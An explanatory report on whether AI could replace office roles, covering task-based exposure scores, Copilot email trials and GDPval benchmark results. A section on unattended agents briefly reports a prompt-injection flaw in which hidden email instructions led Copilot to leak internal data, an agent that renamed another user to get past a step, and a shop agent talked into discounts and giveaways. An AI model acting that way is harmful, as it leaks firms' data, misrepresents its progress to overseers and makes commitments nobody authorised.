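# Whether AI could replace corporate office roles, and what would decide it

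## What office roles consist of and what replacing them would mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, spreadsheets or computer code in response to an instruction. It became widely used after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and makers of office software soon built it into email, document and meeting programs. Much of the work that corporate employees produce takes the same forms. A financial analyst sends a forecast, a project coordinator sends a status report, and both answer messages throughout the day. Employers therefore have reason to ask whether the software could replace these employees.

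A job title is too broad a unit for judging whether AI could replace an office role. Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2003 paper by David Autor and two coauthors with making this approach popular. A new tool usually makes particular activities cheaper or faster rather than taking over a whole job at once, and its effect on the job is the sum of those changes.

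A task is one piece of work, such as answering a client's email or making a ten-slide deck, and its deliverable is the finished file or message. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI tests AI on professional tasks whose deliverables include documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets, and supplies the reference files a worker would need for each task. A role is a paid job as a firm defines it, made up of tasks and the authority and responsibility that go with them.

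The US Department of Labor's public database, O\*NET, lists the tasks of about a thousand occupations, and West Virginia University's *Project Management Specialists* reproduces twenty of its entries for a coordinator role. Some of these tasks produce a file, such as a status presentation, project plan, budget estimate or cost report. Many do not, because the coordinator also asks people for updates, negotiates with suppliers, recruits staff and approves changes to the plan. Typing "approved" moves a deadline or releases money only if the firm has given that particular person the power to do so. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit of its own test, which is that most jobs involve more than the tasks one could write down.

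### One analyst's week

An operations analyst at a mid-sized manufacturer might write the monthly cost report, keep the budget spreadsheets for two projects, and prepare slides for the managers who decide whether those projects continue. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professionals how they divide their working time. The 77 management consultants among them had a mix of data analysis, presentations and meetings close to an in-house analyst's. Most of the week below comes from applying the consultants' average shares to 40 hours. Their five largest categories of core work leave nearly seven hours unaccounted for, and the split of those hours among memos, follow-ups and decisions is illustrative.

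| Part of the week | Hours | What it leaves behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 7.5 | Agreements, sometimes notes | Survey |
| Email and chat | 5.9 | Messages | Survey |
| Administration | 4.0 | Forms, bookings, timesheets | Survey |
| Spreadsheets and data analysis | 3.1 | Spreadsheets | Survey |
| Learning | 2.8 | Nothing a colleague can open | Survey |
| Memos and reports | 2.8 | Documents | Illustration |
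| Making and presenting slides | 2.6 | Slide decks | Survey |
| Unproductive time | 2.4 | Nothing | Survey |
| Chasing colleagues for figures | 2.0 | The missing figures | Illustration |
| Deciding what to recommend | 2.0 | A recommendation | Illustration |
| Dealing with the departments that want the work | 1.8 | A clearer request | Survey ("customer contact") |
| Research | 1.7 | Notes | Survey |
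| Reviewing colleagues' work | 1.4 | Comments | Survey |

These hours are rough, since respondents estimated their own time. The respondents came from a marketplace run by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help build and test AI, and had almost eleven years of experience on average. A junior coordinator would probably spend more time following up with people and less time making decisions.

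Software logs also differ from people's recollections of how they spend their time. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured employees of 66 large firms before any of them received an AI assistant. They spent 5.2 hours a week in video meetings on Microsoft Teams, but 11.7 hours on email, about twice what the table allows for email and chat together. If the logs are closer to the truth for this analyst, the table must overstate the time spent on something else.

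The overall split between communicating and creating looks more reliable. Microsoft reported in 2023, using its own data, that the average employee spent 57% of their time in its office programs communicating and 43% creating documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The analyst's split is similar, with 13.4 hours a week of meetings and messages and 8.5 hours of spreadsheets, memos and slides, or 61% and 39% of the combined time.

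The work is also less orderly than a table suggests. In 2025 data, the average user received 117 emails and 153 Teams messages per working day, and Microsoft found that edits to PowerPoint slides rose 122% in the last ten minutes before a meeting. The fifth of users who receive the most messages and invitations were interrupted every two minutes. The analyst's 2.6 hours on slides are therefore more likely to be spread across the week than spent in one afternoon with a clear brief. The analyst might make a first version on Monday, receive a correction by chat on Wednesday, and change a number just before the meeting.

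### How the software does office work

Most of these tools run on large language models. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. To draft an email, the model takes the user's request and any material they supply, computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the draft, and repeats until the draft is complete. This process doesn't look up facts, so if the analyst asks for a paragraph on March costs and forgets to attach the figures, the model may make up plausible ones. This is usually called hallucination, which means producing a false statement, source or quotation as if it were real.

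An agent is an AI model that works in steps, opening files, using software and checking results, until it submits its work. Its output includes commands, and a surrounding program carries out each one and adds the result to the text from which the model computes its next step. Vidgen and colleagues ran their agents in this kind of loop with nine office applications, including mail, calendar, chat, documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

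To prepare the monthly cost report, an agent might list the files in the project folder, open last month's report for the format, and read the new figures from the ledger. It could then write code to total them, put the totals into the slides, and check the finished deck against the ledger before submitting it. That check can catch a total that does not match its column, but not an invoice that the plant manager mentioned in a meeting and nobody entered in the ledger.

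Both kinds of software can either assist a worker or substitute for one. In assistance, a person still does the task, with AI doing part of it. For example, the assistant inside Microsoft's Outlook that Dillon and colleagues studied can summarize a long email thread and draft a reply, which the worker then corrects and sends. In substitution, AI does a task that a person would otherwise be paid to do, as when a colleague asks for last month's total and an agent finds the number and replies with no analyst involved. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, using the terms "augmentation" and "automation".

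In practice, AI replaces some tasks and creates others at the same time. If an agent makes a slide deck and an analyst spends twenty minutes checking it, AI has replaced the work of making the deck and given the analyst a new task, review, which means checking an AI deliverable before anyone uses it.

### What exposure measures

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs rests on exposure scores, which measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that researchers observe it doing. Readers often mistake these scores for forecasts of job loss.

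Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace most policy uses of the idea of AI exposure to a 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In that paper, a task counts as exposed if a language model tool would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. Human and AI raters judged this from descriptions of the work. Their ratings concern speed and don't show whether any firm would let software do the task alone.

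Anthropic, which develops Claude, has built a measure that adds evidence of actual use. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. It counts fully if AI does it automatically and half if AI assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by working time. If AI made the analyst's slides unaided and assisted with all the email and chat, the analyst's score would be (2.6 × 1 + 5.9 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or about 14%.

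An occupation can look mostly sheltered or almost wholly exposed depending on whether one counts its tasks or the hours they take. The hours spent on a task such as "answer customer inquiries" equal the number of inquiries multiplied by the average length of each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took task frequencies from O\*NET's surveys of workers and used a language model to compare pairs of tasks by how long each instance takes. They then solved for durations that fitted those rankings as closely as possible and filled a seven-hour day. For actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, 37% of the listed tasks are highly exposed, but those tasks fill an estimated 89% of working time because a few long analytical tasks take up most of the day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that even a very high share of exposed time need not mean lower employment or a fully automated occupation.

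Lund and colleagues object more fundamentally that a list of separate tasks leaves out judgment, trust, working relationships, and the knowledge people use but cannot put into words. They point to a replication by Yin and others, who used three newer models to apply the 2023 scoring rules. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and ratings diverged most for supervisory roles and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. The job of an analyst who spends a fifth of the week in meetings is partly supervisory in character, so a single exposure figure for it deserves little weight.

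### Three meanings of "replace"

People who say AI will replace office workers may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) makes a similar point by treating exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment as separate stages.

In the narrowest sense of replacement, AI takes over one task. An agent makes the monthly deck, which saves the analyst up to 2.6 hours, minus the time spent reviewing it. The analyst keeps the same job, title and salary.

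A much larger claim is that AI does most of a role's tasks. If AI took over the analyst's email and chat, administration, spreadsheets, memos, slides, research and following up with people, it would cover 22.1 of the 40 hours, a generous count that includes presenting the slides. The analyst would spend the remaining hours mainly in meetings, handling departments' half-formed requests, reviewing colleagues' work and deciding what to recommend.

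Whether the remaining tasks still make a job depends on how easily the firm can separate them from the tasks AI can do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so the cost of separating tasks matters as much as the number AI can do. In a weak bundle, AI takes some tasks and the job narrows to the rest. The firm cannot reassign the tasks in a strong bundle separately, so AI improves the person's work without replacing them. The analyst's work of chasing figures may belong to a strong bundle, because someone who has spent two days getting figures from the plant knows which ones are uncertain, and managers will ask about those during the presentation.

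Replacement can also mean that the firm employs fewer people, which is the meaning that worries employees most. *The Capability Ladder* calls this displacement and defines it as the net fall in demand for labor after both substitution and productivity gains. It can happen without AI doing most of anyone's role. In a department of sixteen such analysts, 2.6 saved hours each add up to more than 41 hours, roughly one full-time post, and the firm might leave that post empty the next time somebody resigns. AI could also do more than half of every analyst's tasks without the firm employing fewer people, because managers who can now get a cost analysis in a day order three times as many.

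AI can replace this analyst only if its work is good enough for its purpose, and a deck with one wrong total may do more damage than no deck. The full cost of each usable piece, including software, review, and fixing or redoing failed work, must also be lower than the cost of the analyst's version.

Firms usually assign responsibility for uncaught errors through sign-off, in which a named person approves a deliverable and becomes answerable for it. Someone who signs without time to check risks being held responsible for the software's mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues combine these considerations in a model where a firm that minimizes cost gives a task to AI when AI costs less than a person, after adjusting AI's cost for unreliable output, breaches of rules and damage to reputation, and the person's cost for mistakes, absence and turnover.

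Actual firms may also have reasons to prefer AI that such a comparison leaves out. Even if software is no better than an analyst, a manager might prefer it because it is faster or convenient to blame. Where AI is better in every respect, the firm still has to decide whether to use the time saved to employ fewer analysts or to get more work from the same number.

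## Drafting and answering email

Email is a good first test of those conditions. Office programs have offered AI help with it since late 2023, and researchers have measured how this help affects the working time of thousands of employees. Email also takes more of the analyst's week than anything except meetings.

### From the thread to the reply

Suppose a thread of fourteen emails among five people ends with the plant manager asking the operations analyst whether the March cost report will still arrive by Thursday, and whether it will include a correction to the freight costs. The assistant in the mail program gives the model the thread, the analyst's instruction, and sometimes other messages or files it finds by searching the analyst's account. The model then summarizes the thread and drafts a reply for the analyst to correct and send.

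Like the agent's cost report, the summary can be wrong because nobody wrote down a fact it needed. If the finance director told the analyst in the corridor that the freight correction will wait until April, the summary will still present the old plan as current, however good the model is.

Summarizing an email thread means leaving out most of it, and conditions are easy to lose. "We can do Thursday if the carrier's invoice arrives by Tuesday" can turn into "report due Thursday". The analyst, who wrote some of those emails, will probably notice, but a manager who joined at the twelfth message may not, and has little reason to scroll back.

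The most damaging failures can come from drafts containing promises the sender can't keep. A friendly "yes, you'll have it by Thursday, freight correction included" is a very common answer to a request like this one, so a model is likely to produce it when nothing in its input contradicts it. The input doesn't show that the analyst is away on Wednesday, or that only finance can approve the correction. The plant manager then plans around Thursday. If the recipient is a customer, a court may hold the firm to the offer.

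Tone is a smaller but frequent problem. Without other instructions, models tend to write polite, even, slightly formal prose. That suits a stranger, but it reads oddly to someone the analyst has worked beside for six years, and it can sound too warm to a supplier in the middle of a dispute. Samples of the analyst's old emails bring the style closer, but they don't contain the analyst's history with the recipient.

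The analyst has to catch any mistakes in the draft during the final edit. This is quick when the analyst already knows the answer and only needs help wording it, but most of the time saved is lost if the analyst has to reread fourteen emails to check the draft.

### What the largest trial measured

Early laboratory experiments found large productivity gains. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, including delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because each participant had a self-contained task that suited the tool, and nobody had to find the facts first or deal with the recipient afterwards.

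In a study by Dillon and colleagues, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees between September 2023 and October 2024 and gave a randomly chosen half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word. Firms maintained this split for six months and did not require anyone to use the tool for particular tasks. The researchers analyzed activity logs and did not see the content of messages.

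The newest version of the paper, from November 2025, focuses on the second half of the trial. Dillon and colleagues report that in those months the 80% of licensed workers who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. Collab365 Spaces' short digest of the updated paper, *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email*, puts the users' saving at about 17% of their email time. It gives a saving of 1.4 hours, or 12%, for everyone offered the tool, including those who didn't use it.

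A firm that is thinking of buying licenses for a whole department should look at the smaller average, since some of those licenses will sit idle. The larger one estimates what the tool does for a person who uses it. Researchers can't get that estimate by comparing users with non-users, because people who take to a new tool may differ from people who ignore it. They start from the difference between the two random groups and divide it by the extra share of people whom the license turned into users:

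saving per user = saving per person offered the tool ÷ extra share of users

If 100 workers with a license together spend 140 fewer hours a week on email than 100 workers without one, the average saving is 1.4 hours each. If 70 of them use Copilot only because they got a license, the saving is two hours for each of those 70. The two published averages imply that this share is roughly 70%. It is lower than 80%, presumably because some workers in the comparison group got Copilot anyway.

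The same division explains a higher figure that many summaries still repeat from the May 2025 version. That version gave a saving of 1.3 hours for everyone offered the tool, close to the later figure, but 3.6 hours, or 31%, for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. By the same arithmetic, only about 36 in every 100 workers became regular users because of the license. The method credits the entire saving to those 36, including whatever the occasional users saved, so 3.6 hours is probably too high, and two hours is the better estimate.

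A 17% cut in the analyst's 5.9 hours of email and chat would save about an hour a week. If the analyst's true email time is closer to the 11.7 hours in the logs, the same cut would save about two hours.

It is less clear which part of email the tool made faster. Before the trial, participants replied to an average of 13.6 threads a week. Even at ten minutes per thread, replies would have taken only 2.3 of the 11.7 hours a week they spent on email. The rest must have gone on reading, sorting, searching and starting new threads. Much of the saving may therefore have come from summaries rather than drafts, and automating replies alone might leave most email work in place.

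The logs may also overstate the time saved. An email session continues until fifteen minutes pass without the user opening another message, so a ten-minute phone call between two emails counts as email time. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which would shorten the measured time even if each message took as long as before. The bunching has some value of its own, though, because regular users in the May 2025 version gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least thirty minutes without email.

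Little else changed. Regular users replied to about as many threads as comparable workers without the tool, 13.8 a week against 14.1. They still spent a little over five hours in meetings and completed no more documents as main editor than before. The November revision also detects no shift in the number or mix of workers' tasks. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that Copilot users' meeting time rose significantly at about as many firms as it fell.

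Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the pattern. Employees can change how they handle their own inboxes without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. Results were not clearly different for workers with more licensed colleagues, though even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at a firm that gave everyone the tool and reorganized work around it. Saving two hours per person also doesn't eliminate jobs unless the firm decides to use the time that way.

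The product was also new, and each firm could buy at most 300 licenses. The share of licensed workers who used Copilot in a given week fell from a peak of 55% to about 37% in the last two months. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use much better than their industry or earlier work habits did. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a repeat of the trial would probably find better drafts and more use. The AI would still lack information that workers pick up in corridor conversations.

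Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Dillon and colleagues disclose this and say they had full discretion over the results. Random assignment and activity logs also make this evidence harder to skew in Copilot's favor than a survey would be.

### Self-reported savings in the UK government

The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a larger trial, with 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*, whose headline gives this as two working weeks a year.

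That comes to about 2.2 hours a week, close to the two hours in the Microsoft trial, but the two figures measure different things. The officials' estimate covers drafting documents, summarizing meetings and preparing reports as well as messages. It also relies on people's own judgment of how long the work would have taken without the tool, which nobody measured. Such estimates can differ widely from software logs, so a self-reported saving of a few minutes per task is weak evidence.

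The Department for Work and Pensions ran a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* compares survey answers from 1,716 users with answers from 2,535 colleagues who did not have the tool. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73% of users thought the quality of their work had improved. The comparison group makes this evidence stronger than a survey of users alone. But the department did not hand out licenses at random and had no measurements from before the trial, as Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction and work* notes, so users may have differed from non-users from the start. Users also stressed that the drafts needed editing.

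The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical. It gave out 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licenses for three months (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Its evaluators used staff diaries, interviews and observed exercises. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that 72% of users were satisfied and that written tasks such as summarizing emails scored between 74% and 80%, but the headline finding was that the department had no evidence of productivity gains. Staff can like a tool and save time on single tasks without the department getting more done.

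All these trials ended by March 2025, though the press did not report the pensions department's results until February 2026. They tested an assistant that responds only when asked, not agents that work through an inbox.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

The time an email takes to write matters, but so does its effect on the reader. Readers mostly can't tell whether software wrote a message. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants failed to distinguish AI-written self-descriptions from human ones, including descriptions for professional use.

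AI help can improve a conversation when the other person doesn't notice it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, ran two randomized experiments with 1,036 people on the short replies that messaging programs suggest. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But participants who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner more negatively.

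Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) similarly found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written responses made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, as long as the recipients did not know that AI had written them.

In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Cardon and Coman (2025) surveyed about 1,100 professionals about a congratulatory message, varying how much AI help the writer had used. With little help, 83% considered a supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% with a lot of help.

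AI is poorly suited to writing a note of congratulation, because much of what the recipient values is the sender's effort. A plant manager reading an email with the March total probably doesn't care who typed it, as long as the total is right. Using AI probably does more harm to the recipient's opinion of the sender when the message is more personal and the recipient knows the sender's usual style better. Colleagues who exchange messages every day have many chances to suspect that AI wrote them. They also lose time when a two-line answer arrives as five padded paragraphs.

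### Agents that send messages unattended

Software has sent order confirmations and out-of-office replies automatically for decades. Those programs send fixed text under fixed rules. An AI agent writes the text itself and may also choose the recipient, so it can make many more kinds of mistakes.

The largest public experience with AI in this kind of work comes from customer service chat, which resembles routine email. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, with satisfaction scores on a par with those of human staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one.

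Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) showed more clearly how unattended messages go wrong. For about a month, the company's model Claude ran a small shop in the San Francisco office and dealt with customers by chat. Customers talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Like the Thursday deadline, this was a promise the sender couldn't keep, but no analyst reviewed the message before it was sent. In a later phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop did better business, but the agent still proposed hiring a security officer for less than the legal minimum wage.

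An agent can also send the right message to the wrong person. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on office work in a simulated software company, including asking simulated colleagues for information. One agent could not find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name and carried on. The models were early ones, but the case shows why an agent that sends mail should not also be able to edit the address book.

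A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of incoming email in the same input, and it can treat sentences in a stranger's email as instructions. Human clerks face a milder form of this risk. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email and pass internal information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. An agent that reads outside mail, has access to confidential files and can send messages freely is exposed to the same attack, with no employee present to notice.

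### What a firm can hand over

Whether a firm should let software send email unchecked depends more on what an uncaught mistake would cost than on how well the software writes. Suppose an analyst's time costs $60 an hour and checking a short draft takes thirty seconds, or 50 cents. Skipping the check saves money only if it would have prevented less than 50 cents of damage per message on average. If a wrong reply costs a colleague $20 of time to sort out, the firm can tolerate one such error in 40 messages. If it costs $5,000, the limit is one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same agent can be reliable enough for some kinds of email and not others.

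| Kind of email | Who sends it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a colleague for a figure or file in a shared record | Agent | The answer exists in writing, and the colleague can check it |
| Confirming or moving a routine meeting | Agent | Mistakes show up quickly and cost little |
| First reminder about overdue figures | Agent | The wording hardly matters, and the deadline is already set |
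| Second reminder, or a reply to an excuse | Person, from a draft | The sender has to know what lies behind the delay |
| Answer that sets a date or commits another department | Person, from a draft | The sender may lack the time or the authority to deliver |
| Prices, contract terms, complaints | Person with authority, from a draft | The firm may have to honor the message |
| Congratulations, apologies, criticism | Person, with AI help at most on wording | Recipients mark down the sender if they suspect AI |

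The first three rows hold only if the firm restricts the agent to known internal addresses and to files that every recipient is already allowed to see. A firm could extend them to routine customer questions with fixed answers, such as where an order is, if customers can easily reach a person.

These rows may cover a good share of the analyst's messages but probably a much smaller share of the time, because replying with last month's total takes only a minute even without AI. The slow emails are those that require the analyst to find something out first, such as whether Thursday is possible, and a draft saves only the typing on them.

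## Making slides, memos and spreadsheets from a clear brief

Unlike the slowest emails, a slide deck, memo or spreadsheet often starts with a clear request and the facts already in hand, so the remaining work is to turn them into a file that other people can use. Researchers have compared such files made by AI with those made by professionals in some detail.

### How an agent makes a slide deck

The plant manager might ask for eight slides on March costs, in the firm's template and with February's deck as a model. The agent reads the files, then plans the argument, usually as a list of slide titles that each make a point, such as "Freight ran 9% over budget". A bad choice in this plan is hard to notice later, because a deck that leaves out the most important cost can still look complete.

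The agent usually writes a short program that creates the PowerPoint file and sets the position, size and contents of every object on every slide, where the analyst would drag boxes around a screen. That program can run without an error and still produce a bad slide. The code doesn't show how much room a sentence will take up, so a title meant to fill one line may run to two and cover the top of the chart. The analyst would see this at once, but the agent finds out only if it converts each slide into an image and passes the images back to the model, which can then spot the overlap, correct the code and convert the slides again.

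This inspection can miss problems. The agent sees the slides as its own software draws them, while the manager may open the deck on a computer with different fonts. The agent can tell from an image whether a number is legible, but it has to go back to the ledger to check whether the number is right.

Until recently, AI models were weak at following templates, which matters because a monthly deck is mostly last month's deck with new numbers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the model it released in July 2026 can work out layouts, fonts and spacing from an old deck and apply them to new slides. In OpenAI's own example, the previous model dropped parts of the template while updating some figures.

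Memos have less layout to get wrong, and their typical fault is padding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes training that September's model to leave out information the task doesn't need, but gives no figure for how well this works. In a spreadsheet, the faults are in the formulas, where they are easy to miss. If the agent calculates a total itself and types in the result, the sheet looks right at first but is wrong once somebody changes an input. A quick test is to change one input and see whether the total updates.

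### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, financial analysts and project management specialists. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they are the ones with the highest total wages among those that people do mainly on a computer.

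Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable that a professional made. At least three people reviewed every task. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and its main results come from these. The median public task takes a professional about five hours, and a quarter take ten hours or more.

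Another expert from the same occupation grades each deliverable, using the request, the reference files and unlabeled versions by the AI and the professional. The expert ranks the versions and explains the choice in writing, which took over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. OpenAI usually reports the share that the AI won or tied.

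Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

### One task from brief to grade

Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster includes one complete brief, for something close to a procedural memo. The worker is a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The club wants a PDF that shows the concierge team how to enter these reservations. The request comes with two Word files, one with the steps and one with screenshots. The PDF has to include every step, tool and system, use the screenshots, look professionally branded, and work in print and on screen.

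An agent would extract the text and pictures, match each screenshot to its step, lay out the pages, and check them as images. It could lose by skipping a step, leaving out a screenshot, printing one too small to read, or submitting a Word file when the club asked for a PDF. The brief also requires branding, and unless one of the files contains the club's logo, the agent must either invent branding or do without.

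The grader, an experienced concierge, can check both PDFs against the two Word files but can't make a reservation to see whether the steps work. If the club changed its software last month, both versions could be wrong, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Before the task began, someone had also done the hardest part of writing a procedure, getting the people who enter reservations to describe what they actually do.

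### Why models lost in 2025

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 39%, up from about 12% for the older GPT-4o. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their results fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer task gives a model more chances to leave something out, and one omission can make it lose a comparison.

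Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the experts' written reasons into types of failure. The table adds up their detailed categories.

| Reason the AI's version lost (share of all comparisons) | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, content or visuals missing, or wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
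| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Grok and Google's Gemini often failed to supply a promised file. Factual errors account for few losses in any column, though experts can only report the errors they find. These reasons cover less than a third of Claude's losses. In the other cases, the expert may have liked the professional's version better or given a reason too vague to classify.

GPT-5's work was often usable even when graders preferred the professional's. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were, and they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the original grader, preferred the AI's version.

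GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. Roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. A firm that used them unchecked would have had a serious problem with about one file in 55.

OpenAI fixed some of these failures by giving GPT-5 a longer prompt, which told it to convert every page to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the files with the request before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their work as images rose from 15% to 97%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, so in 2025 the model still often failed to notice or repair faults, even after inspecting its work.

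### How far the win rate has risen

OpenAI has published higher scores with each of several later models.

| Date | Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | Human experts |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | | Human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 49.8% | Human experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | | Not stated |
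| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the latest results that OpenAI explicitly credits to human judges. Experts preferred GPT-5.2's work to a professional's in 49.8% of comparisons, rated the two equal in 21.1%, and preferred the professional's in 29.1%. If a firm wants the same work for less money, ties count as successes, which makes the rate 70.9%, and GPT-5.2 made its files for less than 1% of a professional's cost before any review. If the firm wants better work, only the wins count.

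The highest rate, 84.9%, comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Human judges probably did this grading too, because OpenAI recommends human grading for GDPval, but the announcement doesn't confirm this. If GPT-5.5's losses were as severe as GPT-5's, about 4% of its deliverables would be unfit for use. Newer models' failures may be milder or harder to see.

AI also got better at making spreadsheets over the same months. On OpenAI's internal test of the financial models a junior investment banker might build, the average score rose from 59.1% for GPT-5.1 to 68.4% for GPT-5.2 and 87.3% for GPT-5.4.

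OpenAI designed GDPval, runs it and sells some of the models it ranks, though to its credit it published a first round that a competitor won. Later scores may also have risen by more than the models' general ability improved, because 220 of the tasks have been public since 2025 and any developer can train its models on similar work.

### Ratings from AI graders

OpenAI's later announcements give no new win rate against professionals. The most current public scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In its version, GDPval-AA, models do OpenAI's tasks with a command line and a web browser, and AI graders compare pairs of deliverables without knowing which model made them. AI graders cost far less than experts who spend an hour on each comparison.

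The result is an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. On the usual Elo scale, it gives the share of comparisons that a model should win against another:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and rates other models relative to it. The last column below applies the formula.

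| Model | Released | Rating | Expected wins against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1866 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | October 2026 | 1857 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 1856 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1830 | 79% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | November 2026 | 1809 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1733 | 68% |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the top three are practically level. A firm could reasonably choose among them by price.

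None of this measures how often AI beats a person. The scale's fixed point is another AI model, whose rating Artificial Analysis could have set at 1000 without changing any comparison. A model could be rated 1866 whether every model on the list were worse than a professional or every one were better.

On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which means it should win about four in five comparisons between the two. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol probably does better, but its lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't show how much better. AI graders may reward qualities that experts care less about, and a model can beat its predecessor on style while making the same mistakes that lost it comparisons with people.

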